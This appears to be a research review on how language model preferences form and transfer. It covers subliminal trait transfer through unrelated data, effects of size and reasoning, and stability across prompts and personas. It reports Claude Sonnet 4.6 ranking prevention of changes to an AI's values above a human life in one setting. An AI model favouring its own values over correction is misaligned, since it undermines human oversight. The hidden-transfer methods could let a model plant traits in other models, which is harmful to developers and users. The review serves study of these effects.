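### When transfer fails or misses its target

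A preference tied to one word of the prompt is easily lost when the prompt changes. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student named wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under the default Qwen prompt.

Transfer also depends on the training method. In LoRA, a setting called the rank determines how complex a change the added weights can make. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. Nief and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues report the same for three models. But Tang and colleagues did get transfer by training all the weights of a Pythia model with 160 million weights.

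Results for Llama 3.1 also conflict. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in it, but Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 8B students named the intended animal almost every time. A failure under one set of training choices is therefore weak evidence that a model is immune. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns that researchers may instead overestimate transfer by concentrating on the preferences that happened to transfer.

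Even a successful transfer can be imprecise. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), a teacher that favoured emerald raised the student's probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. More data can make the transfer more precise. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teacher's favourite gained most for only 2 of 16 animals after 1,000 examples, but for 14 after 40,000.

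A student may also pick up the subject without the teacher's attitude to it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers with instructions to love or hate something. These are the shares of answers that named it as a favourite:

| Subject | Teacher loves it | Teacher hates it |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 42% | 39% |
| Owl | 9% | 0% |
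| Crimson | 65% | 3% |

The original model named cats only 8% of the time, so a student can come to favour something its teacher rejects. The results for owls and crimson show that this doesn't always happen.

### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues tested which parts of a shared history matter. They fine-tuned small base models to favour an animal, had them write numbers, and trained students that shared some or none of the teacher's origins. A student counted as a success if its probability for the animal was higher than that of every control student:

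| Models | What teacher and student share | Successful students | Median rise among them, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Initial weights and text, in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Text only | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Initial weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | Text only | 48% | 3.4 |
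| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | Neither, and different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

Preferences can transfer between models without a shared base, but a shared base makes transfer far stronger. Sharing initial weights helped more than sharing data order in Pythia, but slightly less than sharing the pretraining text in OLMo. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so transfer may be weaker in practice.

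The advantage of a shared base disappeared in another form of distillation, in which the student generates the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This method gives the student more direct information, because the teacher's probabilities cover animal names even where the text mentions no animals. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding animal names sharply reduced transfer.

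Ordinary prose can also carry a preference between model families. draganover, Bhongade and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, passed on a positive attitude to subjects such as New York City and Ronald Reagan through normal-looking text. The teacher doesn't even have to write anything. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a method that selects pairs from an existing preference dataset. If $y^+$ is the better-rated answer to prompt $x$ and $y^-$ the other, each pair gets the score

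$$w = \log\frac{p(y^+\mid x,s)}{p(y^-\mid x,s)} - \log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p(y^-\mid x)}$$

where $s$ is a system prompt that describes the preference. A high score means that the prompt makes the teacher lean more towards the better-rated answer. Preference optimisation on the highest-scoring pairs, after a correction for length, passes on the trait even to students from other bases. Two developers who filter the same public dataset with different models could therefore give their assistants different preferences by accident.

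A student may also associate the style it copies with the model that produced it. *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes training OLMo-3-32B's base model on Claude Sonnet 4's answers to everyday questions, with all mentions of models and companies removed. The student then called itself Claude in 52.8% of replies, compared with 2.8% after training on human answers. The suggested cause is that pretraining text contains many examples of Claude's writing under Claude's name. But a student can adopt another model's identity without adopting all its opinions. A Qwen model that often called itself Claude after such training still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China in all five samples, while Claude's own answers were noncommittal. Each experiment used only one random seed.

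### From laboratory students to released models

A model can acquire a preference from data that has no visible connection to it, most easily when teacher and student share a base model. Nobody has shown that a released model acquired a favourite this way. In the experiments, the teachers were instructed or trained to be obsessed with one animal, and most of the students learned only from their teacher's output. A commercial assistant learns from a mixture of sources, and a teacher's ordinary preference, such as a liking for gouda, would probably leave a much weaker signal in the numbers or code it generates.

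Conditions for hidden transfer are most favourable when a developer trains a new model on its predecessors' output, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders don't know whether those models share a base. Even in that case, open copying is a simpler explanation. If a predecessor calls its characters Marcus, the name appears in the new model's training data, much as the goblins were visible in the data from OpenAI's feedback loop.

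Similarities between released models don't prove that one learned from another. When Sun and colleagues gave Grok's replies to a classifier trained on five other models, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. Grok may have learned from ChatGPT's answers, or both may have learned from similar human examples. Grok could also have picked up ChatGPT's style without its developer intending it, because so much of ChatGPT's writing is now on the web.

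## Model size and step-by-step reasoning

Developers often release a model in several sizes, measured by the number of weights, so siblings with different preferences often differ in size too. A larger sibling may have a firmer preference, naming cheddar in 95% of its answers where the smaller one names it in 60%, or it may favour another cheese. Siblings can also differ in whether they reason step by step before answering, and this reasoning can change a model's answers even when its weights stay the same.

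### Larger siblings tell more similar stories

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 20 chat models 1,100 open-ended requests, such as "Tell me a riddle", and collected ten answers to each. A classifier then counted how many of the ten were meaningfully different. The average fell from 5.66 for the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights to 3.03 for the one with 27 billion. Among Llama 3 models, it fell from 6.74 at 1 billion weights to 2.49 at 70 billion. But it was higher, at 3.20, for the Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights, and GPT-4o gave slightly more varied answers than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

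Some of the small models' variety comes from poor answers. On a second score, which also counts quality, the smallest Llama fell behind the one with 8 billion weights. But the smallest Gemma still beat the largest on that score, so its extra variety was useful.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model described every story with one word for each of eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location and the genre. If $p_c$ is the distribution of words for attribute $c$, the diversity score is the average entropy:

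$$H = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{c=1}^{8} H(p_c)$$

Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones, even when they listed ideas before writing. The exception was Llama, whose diversity stayed roughly constant across sizes when the prompt asked for several different stories in one conversation, though it was still below that of the base models.

Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models imitate their fine-tuning data more closely, and that these data are less varied than pretraining text. In their experiments, models that predicted held-out fine-tuning examples better also wrote less varied stories, and adding fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. When they fine-tuned a model on stories with only 5, 14 or 48 topics, it wrote about a wider range of topics when the data covered more of them. If this explanation is right, size makes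 a model's preferences firmer only when its fine-tuning data are narrow, and the data still determine which answer it favours.

### Choices between tasks and news sources

Stories can be used to measure variety, and forced choices to measure how strongly a model prefers one option. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between pairs of options, each a question or an occupational task, and start on the one they chose. They measured coherence by how rarely a model's choices among three options formed a cycle. They measured strength as the average distance between 50% and the fitted probability of choosing one option over the other. This score ranges from 0 for a model that always chooses at random to 0.5 for one that always chooses the same option in each pair.

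More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues also found for choices between hypothetical outcomes. For questions, a general capability index correlated at −0.67 with the rate of cycles and at 0.51 with preference strength. For occupational tasks, the index correlated at 0.55 with strength, but its link with coherence is less certain. Without the models that had strong order biases, its correlation with the rate of cycles shrank to −0.25, which could easily be chance.

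The capability index, which combines results from many tests, is also an imperfect proxy for size because a newer model can outscore an older one of the same size. Release date predicted the strength of preferences between questions even better than the index did, with a correlation of 0.62. Wang and colleagues do not claim that any of these measures causes the trends.

More capable models also had different preferences. They were more likely to pick the shorter version of a tedious task, such as sorting words, than of a creative one, such as writing metaphors. Models' rankings of occupational tasks tended to resemble those of similarly capable models. If greater capability only made preferences firmer, the rankings would not change.

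*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) studied preferences for news outlets, research journals and online shops in 12 models. In one test, a model saw two versions of the same news story, attributed to different outlets, and had to choose the one it judged to have higher journalistic standards. A model with no preference would choose every outlet about half the time. Larger models, such as Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 7B, deviated more from this even split than the smallest Llama and Qwen models, and their preferences varied more from source to source. Models with strong preferences also tended to rank the sources similarly.

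A small model may have weak preferences because it knows little about the options. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given the outlet's name, but only 53% when given its handle on the social network X. Khan and colleagues infer that the model did not reliably connect the handle to the outlet. A small model could similarly look indifferent between cheeses because it knows little about them.

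Two of the 12 models shared the same base, Llama 3.1 8B. Meta had tuned one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek had fine-tuned the other on reasoning text from its R1 model. Their preferences still differed markedly, so post-training can change preferences without changing model size.

### No steady trend in the one-word census

Parikh's census includes several families whose names give the models' sizes. This table lists each family's results from its smallest model to its largest:

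| Family | Weights, in billions | Surprisal, in bits | Different answers in eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 20, 120 | 1.88, 1.32 | 2.6, 1.7 |
| Nemotron 3 | 30, 120, 550 | 2.09, 1.38, 1.25 | 2.8, 2.1, 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9, 27, 122 | 1.45, 1.28, 1.35 | 1.9, 1.7, 1.8 |
| Granite 4.2 | 8, 30 | 1.72, 1.69 | 2.1, 2.2 |
| Hermes 3 | 70, 405 | 1.81, 1.95 | 1.8, 2.0 |

In the first two families, larger models gave more conventional answers and repeated themselves more. In the other three, the differences in surprisal are within the margin of error. Commercial product lines are also inconsistent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

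The answers that most models share do not come from small models. Parikh separated 87 models from major laboratories from 18 others, mostly small open models and models tuned to play characters. The most common answer had an average share of 64% in the first group and 56% in the second, and the two groups had the same favourite in 82 of 96 categories. The second group also gave some rarer answers. However, its models had different developers and often lighter post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

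A small model can also put virtually all its probability on one answer. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probabilities that open models give to each number when asked for a random one. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights gave 17 a probability of 1.000 for the range 1 to 30 when its reply had to start with "Answer:". Its base model gave all 30 numbers nearly equal probabilities.

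Larger models aren't reliably better at varying their answers on request either. In *UnpredictaBench*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) asked models for random draws from known distributions. A model passed a task if a statistical test could not distinguish 100 of its answers from genuine draws. With reasoning off, Qwen3.5 2B passed 17.7% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 4.7%. But a Nemotron model with 120 billion weights was among the best performers.

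### What reasoning does to the answer

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some let the user switch this off. The answer then depends on what the model wrote first. If $r$ is a possible piece of reasoning, the probability of answer $a$ is

$$P(a) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(a \mid r)$$

Step-by-step reasoning can change how often a model gives an answer, even though its weights stay the same. Suppose a model names cheddar 55% of the time without reasoning. With reasoning, 80% of its chains describe cheddar as the best-known cheese, and 95% of those end in "cheddar". The other chains end in "cheddar" 40% of the time, which brings cheddar's share to 84%. Chains that cover a wide range of cheeses could instead make the answers more varied.

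Parikh's results suggest that reasoning usually makes models' answers more conventional. Across 25 models that allow reasoning to be switched off, average surprisal was 1.54 bits at the default setting and 2.10 bits without reasoning, and 22 of the models gave more conventional answers at the default. Surprisal compares each answer with those that other models gave at their own default settings, so some of the gap may arise because many of those models were reasoning too. It is also unclear how often a model's favourite answer changed, since surprisal can rise either because the favourite is unusual or because the answers are more varied.

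The average gap of 0.56 bits is almost as large as the 0.57 bits between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Two models from the same family could therefore seem to have different preferences only because one reasons by default. Wang and colleagues, for example, compared Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning to Claude Sonnet 4.6 without it. In their study, models that reasoned also had much weaker order biases on average, which could make their choices look more coherent. Many of the most capable models reasoned, so part of the apparent effect of capability may come from reasoning.

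The same problem affects comparisons between studies, such as Parikh's and Bruckner's, which used different reasoning settings. Ansari switched reasoning off for Qwen3 because the smallest Qwen3 model otherwise begins its reply with a reasoning marker more than 99.9% of the time. Ansari warns that the results may not apply to the default mode. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines models that keep writing out reasoning even after a user has turned it off.

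### When reasoning narrows answers and when it doesn't

The effect of reasoning on variety depends on the task and the model. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), switching reasoning on made Qwen3-8B's research ideas more alike. The share that proposed to connect existing lines of work rose from 49.7% to 71.1%. But in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), the same model answered only 42 when asked for random numbers with reasoning off. Reasoning may help with random numbers because different chains of reasoning can lead to different choices. Abaskohi and colleagues likewise found that reasoning somewhat improved random draws, though no model became reliable.

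*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) concludes that reasoning has at most a mild effect on how similar stories are, and that the effect depends on the model family. Reasoning made Qwen3's stories more alike, but the OLMo 3.1 version that reasons wrote less similar stories than the version that doesn't. The OLMo versions also had different post-training, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

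Karouzos and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning without changing the weights. They inserted an empty reasoning block before the replies of OLMo 3 7B's Think models, so the models answered immediately. Accuracy fell on difficult tasks, but the answers were generally no more varied. Stories were a small exception, as their variety rose by 0.046, compared with a loss of about 0.34 since the base model. Most of the narrowing in these models is therefore in the weights. This doesn't contradict Parikh's result, because a model can switch to a more conventional favourite without giving more or fewer different answers.

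Reasoning changed few answers in a study of moral dilemmas. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 scenarios, with light reasoning and with reasoning off (or at its minimum, for Gemini). The majority verdict changed on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and on up to 9% for Qwen3.5. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

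On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with reasoning. Some increase would be likely even if reasoning had no effect, because Madur selected these scenarios for their initial disagreement. Agreement over all 100 scenarios hardly changed. The study therefore gives little reason to expect reasoning to remove differences between models.

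### Does size matter on its own?

A fair test of size would compare small and large models with the same training text, post-training and reasoning setting. Published comparisons mostly use finished products. The Llama models in *NoveltyBench*, for example, come from three releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), so they may differ in post-training as well as size.

Springer and colleagues came closest to a fair test by training three models of their own. All three had the same design and drew on the same sources of text, and all went through SFT on the same examples. These are their diversity scores for stories:

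| Version | 0.6 billion weights | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Loss | 1.38 | 1.83 | 1.68 |

The two larger models lost more diversity than the smallest, but the largest was as varied as the smallest after fine-tuning. The larger models also trained on more text. The Qwen2.5 models in the same study might show a clearer effect because they cover a wider range of sizes, with the largest having 144 times as many weights as the smallest.

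The researchers then trained another set of models to write short tags, such as a topic and a location, before each story. Fine-tuning barely changed which tags the models chose. After this training, the largest model scored 8.30 and the smallest 7.87. Larger models therefore don't have to become less varied, and the effect of size depends on how the developer trains them.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also found no consistent link between model size and the stability of factual beliefs in 12 instruction-tuned models. Models of the same size sometimes differed substantially.

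Size may therefore strengthen the narrowing that post-training causes, but nobody has shown that it makes preferences firmer on its own. There is even less evidence that size determines which answer a model favours. If a large model names gouda and a smaller model from the same family names cheddar, differences in their training data, post-training or reasoning settings could also explain the result.

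## Whether preferences last across prompts and contexts

Most of the favourites reported so far come from a single wording of each question. If a small change in the prompt turns gouda into cheddar, a difference between two related models may depend as much on the question as on their training. Four kinds of change test different things:

- Rewording keeps the meaning, as when "Name a cheese" becomes "Give me the name of a cheese".
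- Reordering keeps the question but lists the options in a different order.
- A changed request asks for something else, such as an unusual cheese.
- A changed role or setting keeps the question, but the model answers it as a villain, for example, or while writing a news article.

A preference can last through one of these changes but not another, and lasting isn't always a good sign. A model that names the same cheese when the question is reworded is consistent, but if it names that cheese again when asked for an unusual one, it may be failing to follow the request.

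### Fifty ways to ask for a preference

Blumer and colleagues tested the effect of rewording. They had a language model paraphrase "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until they had 50 prompts, such as "Which name, from the pair, gets your vote?" They gave five models 200 pairs of popular baby names with every prompt, showing each pair in both orders. They ran similar tests with numbers and with names of fictional cities.

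Their measure is the winning fraction. For a feature such as "more popular among babies born in 2020", it is the share of comparisons in which the model chose the name with more of that feature. If the more popular name wins 290 of a prompt's 400 comparisons, the winning fraction for that prompt is 0.725. A value of 0.5 means that the model leans neither way. These are the lowest and highest averages among the five models:

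| Feature | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Larger number | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Name more popular in 2020 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Name more popular in 1960 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Name starts with a vowel | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Longer name | 0.48 | 0.56 |

Averaged over 50 prompts, all five models leaned towards larger numbers and recent names, but some prompts reversed the preference. When asked "which one would you put first?", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the name that came first in the alphabet. With numbers, it chose the smaller one, which comes first on the number line, although it preferred the larger number in 70% of comparisons overall. The word "first" explains this reversal. Other prompts gave unusual results for no obvious reason, including "Please identify your preferred option among these two names."

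Chance doesn't explain such differences, because with 400 comparisons, random sampling typically moves a winning fraction of 0.70 by only about 0.02. Some models are more sensitive to wording than others. In the tests with numbers, the choice of prompt accounted for 19.5% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5's results but only 3.6% in Gemini 3 Flash's, an amount that sampling noise alone could produce.

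Consistent answers don't prove that a model has a preference. In an earlier set of comparisons that covered every pair, Blumer and colleagues looked for the ranking that contradicted the fewest of a model's choices. Even the best ranking contradicted a third of the choices when the prompt was "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" It contradicted only 0.2% when the prompt was "which one would you put first?", because that wording turned a question of taste into a sorting task.

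### Does the model matter more than the wording?

Huang and colleagues, who asked nine open models for the probabilities of travel destinations, restaurants and products, conclude that the choice of model affects the answers more than the wording does. Their main comparison covers air travel and three sizes of Llama. The table gives their Jensen–Shannon divergences, converted to bits:

| What changed | Divergence |
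|---|---|
| Llama 8B to 405B | 0.72 |
| Llama 8B to 70B | 0.68 |
| Llama 70B to 405B | 0.53 |
| Traveller's age | 0.48 |
| Small or large departure airport | 0.45 |
| Traveller's education | 0.38 |
| With or without a description of the traveller | 0.19 |
| Summer or winter | 0.14 |

None of the prompt changes in the table is a rewording. Older and younger travellers may prefer different destinations, so a model should change its answer when the traveller's age changes. Huang and colleagues tested rewording separately, with five paraphrases. Across the paraphrases, the entropy of the answers varied by about 5% and the probability of the most likely answer by about 14%. These figures suggest that rewording has a small effect, but they measure only how spread out the answers are, so the favourite destination could change without affecting them.

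Much of the two largest divergences, between the smallest Llama and the two larger ones, may be noise, because the smallest model's answers to one unchanged prompt differed from each other by 0.70 bits on average. The 70B and 405B models were more consistent, with repeated answers differing by 0.25 and 0.22 bits. The difference between these two models was well above that, at 0.53 bits, and they had the same most likely destination for only 30% of 20 traveller profiles. However, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is too close in size to the effects of age and airport to rank the three with confidence.

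The two sibling models therefore differ from each other about as much as one of them shifts when the traveller's age changes. This difference is substantial, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning is unlikely to account for it.

### Moving the options

The order of the options affects some models' choices more than their content does. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever baby name came first in 82% of Blumer and colleagues' comparisons, and the name more popular in 2020 in 65%. These figures imply that the model chose the more popular name only about a third of the time when that name came second. The other four models chose the first name between 51% and 57% of the time.

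The direction of the order bias depends on the subject, as Wang and colleagues also found with tasks. GPT-5 Mini had almost no order bias with baby names, but it chose the first of two fictional cities only 39% of the time. Prompts phrased as commands also tended to favour the first option.

Long lists may be less of a problem for the strongest favourites. When Huang and colleagues shuffled their list of 300 airports 15 times, Chicago's O'Hare was among the five most likely destinations every time.

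### Asking for any name in the world

In half the trials of the "Marcus" experiment, Smith used a longer prompt. The prompt allowed names from any culture and any time in history, and instructed the model to imagine all such names as "a flat, uniform distribution" and choose one at random. Across the five Claude models, the longer prompt more than doubled the number of different names and added one bit of entropy.

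Claude Sonnet 4.5 became less varied, however:

| Prompt | Most common men's names | Most common women's names | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Marcus 26%, James 14%, Michael 8% | Emma 8%, Sophia 7%, Sarah 6% | 3.9 bits |
| Any culture, uniform | Hiroshi 20%, Henrik 8% | Amara 48% | 3.1 bits |

The percentages appear to be shares of all the answers, with men's and women's names combined. Half the requests were for women's names, so 48% means that nearly all the women's names were Amara. Without random text in the prompt, Sonnet 4.5 gave Amara in all 105 replies.

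According to Smith, the models respond to the idea of diversity by choosing names that signal it, such as Saoirse and Ekundayo, rather than drawing from all names equally. Supervised fine-tuning makes answers less dependent on superficial differences in the prompt, but a request for names from around the world differs in meaning from a request for any name.

Parikh found a similar pattern with fruit. When 44 models had to name an unusual fruit, they gave 12 different answers, compared with four when the prompt simply asked for a fruit. But most of the answers were still either durian (44%) or rambutan (34%).

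A model that prefers apples can still choose durian when asked for an unusual fruit, because that is a different question. A preference under one request is poor evidence of the preference under another. Two sibling models that choose gouda and cheddar when asked for a cheese might give the same answer when asked for an unusual cheese.

### Adding random text

Smith also added random text to the prompt without changing the request. Some prompts contained 16, 32 or 64 random characters, and others contained four or eight random English words. The text was different each time.

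Adding random text usually made the answers more varied. Without it, the models gave 288 different names in total, and with the most effective kind they gave nearly 800. Longer strings of characters didn't help more. The models gave 672 names with 16 characters and 593 with 64. Four ordinary words worked better than any string of characters, perhaps because words have associations that can lead to different names.

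Some favourites didn't change at all. Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" 111 times in a row to the plain prompt, although each request contained a different string of 32 characters. Under the longer prompt, Sonnet 4.5 answered "Amara" 93 times in a row with 16 random characters and 114 times in a row with 32. No model gave the same answer every time when the requests contained random words.

Sonnet 4.5's preference for Amara therefore persisted despite random characters but depended on the request. Under the plain prompt, it gave women many different names, including Emma, Sophia and Sarah. Someone who tested only random strings would have concluded that the preference was almost impossible to change.

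### The dispute over stable utilities

Names and fruits are trivial, but Mazeika and colleagues make a stronger claim, that large models' choices between states of the world reflect coherent value systems. They fitted utilities to the choices GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini made under different conditions and compared the results. The utilities correlated highly across seven languages, different phrasings, different option labels, and prompts with and without typing errors. They also stayed stable when the question followed long extracts from software projects.

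Other experiments also show that one ranking can describe a model's choices well when the questions are asked in the same way. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices that were not used to fit them. But this accuracy doesn't establish that the same ranking would apply in a different setting.

Mazeika and colleagues added software extracts that were unrelated to the choice. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead made the choice part of a writing task in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They told five models that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog, or gave them no setting. Each model could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing between two options.

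The first comparisons covered 15 countries and six traits, such as which country has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Changing the setting produced a significant difference in 37% of tests. For one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting also did so in 37% of tests, but paraphrasing did so in only 10% and changing the temperature in 5%. About 5% of tests would reach significance by chance, so temperature had no detectable effect.

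They then fitted utilities to 50 outcomes, similar to those of Mazeika and colleagues. The rankings in different settings had an average correlation of 0.96, which sounds almost perfect. But the correlation can hide many small changes. If $d_i$ is the number of places that outcome $i$ moves and $n$ is the number of outcomes, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In a ranking of 50 outcomes, nearly every outcome could move four places and the correlation with the original ranking would still be 0.96. In the experiment, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings.

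Some of those changes affected serious choices. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death, for deaths in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video blog, and for none in the other settings.

Exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as equal to one life, were less stable than rankings. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Sampling noise inflates this figure, because the highest of five noisy estimates would exceed the lowest even if the true rate were the same in every setting. Between any two settings, the rates typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

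Although the two studies draw different conclusions, both support a stable broad order in which saving lives ranks above receiving money, which ranks above debt. Trhlik and colleagues also show that finer rankings and exact exchange rates depend on the setting. Mazeika and colleagues' estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life is therefore best read as a result for their prompt. Nobody has shown whether the model would even favor atheist lives over Christian ones in a news article or a school essay.

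It is less clear that the models' values change between settings. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it predicts a Reddit user would write. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave debts higher utilities in that setting, which is easier to explain as a choice that suits the post than as a liking for debt. Trhlik and colleagues leave this question open. They also found that a prompt with no setting moved all five models towards richer countries compared with their averages, so leaving out the setting doesn't reveal a model's underlying preferences.

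### Several rankings in one model

Changes of setting may bring out rankings that are already present under a fixed prompt. Chawla and colleagues model a choice between options $i$ and $j$ as a mixture of several rankings:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

The model uses ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of option $i$ in that ranking. With probability $\alpha_k$, it chooses at random instead.

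Two siblings can also differ in how often they use each of their rankings. Suppose both have one ranking that puts gouda first and another that puts cheddar first. If one sibling uses the gouda ranking 70% of the time and the other uses it 30% of the time, their usual choices will be opposite even though their rankings are the same. Chawla and colleagues found models that disagreed overall but shared some of their component rankings on moral dilemmas.

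The effective number of rankings is the exponential of the entropy of their weights, measured in nats. Two equally likely rankings count as 2, while two with weights of 90% and 10% count as 1.4. Gemma 4 31B had 1.00 effective rankings for moral dilemmas but 3.12 for jokes, so the number depends on the subject as well as the model.

These rankings aren't necessarily sets of values, however. OLMo 3 7B had 4.86 effective rankings when it had to choose the city with the larger population. Cities have only one correct ranking by population, so some of the model's rankings probably reflect inconsistent knowledge or errors. The method is also less reliable with five or more rankings.

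### Opposed personas, partly shared preferences

A changed role can reverse a preference more directly. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, examined what happens inside two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 122B, when a prompt gives them different personas. They first fitted utilities to the default assistant's choices between tasks. They then trained a linear probe, which predicts each task's utility from the model's internal representation $x$:

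$$\hat{\mu} = w\cdot x + b$$

The probe's weights $w$ define a direction in the model's internal space. The further a task's representation lies along this direction, the more likely the probe predicts the model is to choose that task. The predictions correlated with the utilities of new tasks at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. They also changed with the prompt. For example, telling the model "you adore cheese" raised the scores of tasks about cheese.

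To test whether the direction affects choices, the researchers added it to Gemma's representation of one task and subtracted it from the other. The probability that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% with strong steering against it to 99% with strong steering towards it. A random direction had no effect.

They then gave the models other personas, including an evil one. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that had only learned what the assistant likes should have done slightly worse than chance at predicting them. The actual probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's utilities. Pushing Gemma along the assistant's direction also changed the choices of all six other personas, on average from about 5% to 95%.

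The personas therefore seem to share part of the mechanism for preferring a task, while differing in which tasks they prefer. The overlap is limited, since a correlation of 0.24 explains only about 6% of the variance. Gilg and colleagues also found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the personas. "The model's preference" normally means the preference of its default assistant, and a prompt that changes the persona can also change the preference.

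### When context stops having an effect

Post-training can also make a preference too stable. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism, using questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers. They then tested which side the models chose by default and whether the models could take the other side when told to.

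The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics left out of training. At first they could still argue for the opposite side on request. With more training, they increasingly chose the trained side even when the prompt asked for the other. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In free-form answers, the ability to take the other side lasted longer but eventually declined too.

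Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models understood the instruction but refused to follow it. They described one side and asked only which of the two answers matched it. On most questions where a model couldn't take the requested side, it also couldn't identify the matching answer. The researchers then trained the final Llama versions to identify matching answers. After a small number of updates, both this ability and the ability to take the requested side rose from near zero to over 90%, while the default preference largely remained.

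A model's default preference is therefore separate from its ability to depart from it. Two sibling models may both recommend a dish with cheese by default, but only one may switch to a vegan dish when the user asks for it. Tests of default answers alone can't detect this difference. The experiment used deliberately one-sided training, and Dierking and colleagues don't present it as a description of commercial models, whose training combines many aims.

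### When a preference belongs to the model

The claim "this model prefers X" is justified if X remains the favourite across varied rewordings, every order of the options and several ordinary settings. The tests must also use the default persona and run each prompt enough times. Testing only one wording or one setting supports only the narrower claim "this model prefers X under this prompt". A different answer to a changed request or under an assigned persona doesn't count against the general claim, because the prompt has changed which answer is appropriate.

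The number of wordings matters as much as the number of runs, and the same arithmetic applies to both. If X is a model's favourite under all of 5 randomly drawn wordings, the model could still have a different favourite under up to 45% of other wordings, at 95% confidence. This upper limit falls to 26% with 10 wordings and 6% with 50. Running one wording a hundred times does not lower the limit.

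Claude Haiku 4.5's preference for recent baby names does not meet this standard, because the order of the names can reverse it. In the other four models, the preference held in both orders on average over the 50 prompts, but Blumer and colleagues did not test it in other settings. The published results show Opus 4.5's preference for "Marcus" and Claude Fable 5's preference for gouda only under particular prompts, though both may well be more general.

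To show that two models that share pretraining data have different preferences, researchers should give both the same set of prompts and check whether the difference persists across most of them. Otherwise, two models with similar preferences could appear to differ because one wording affects them differently.

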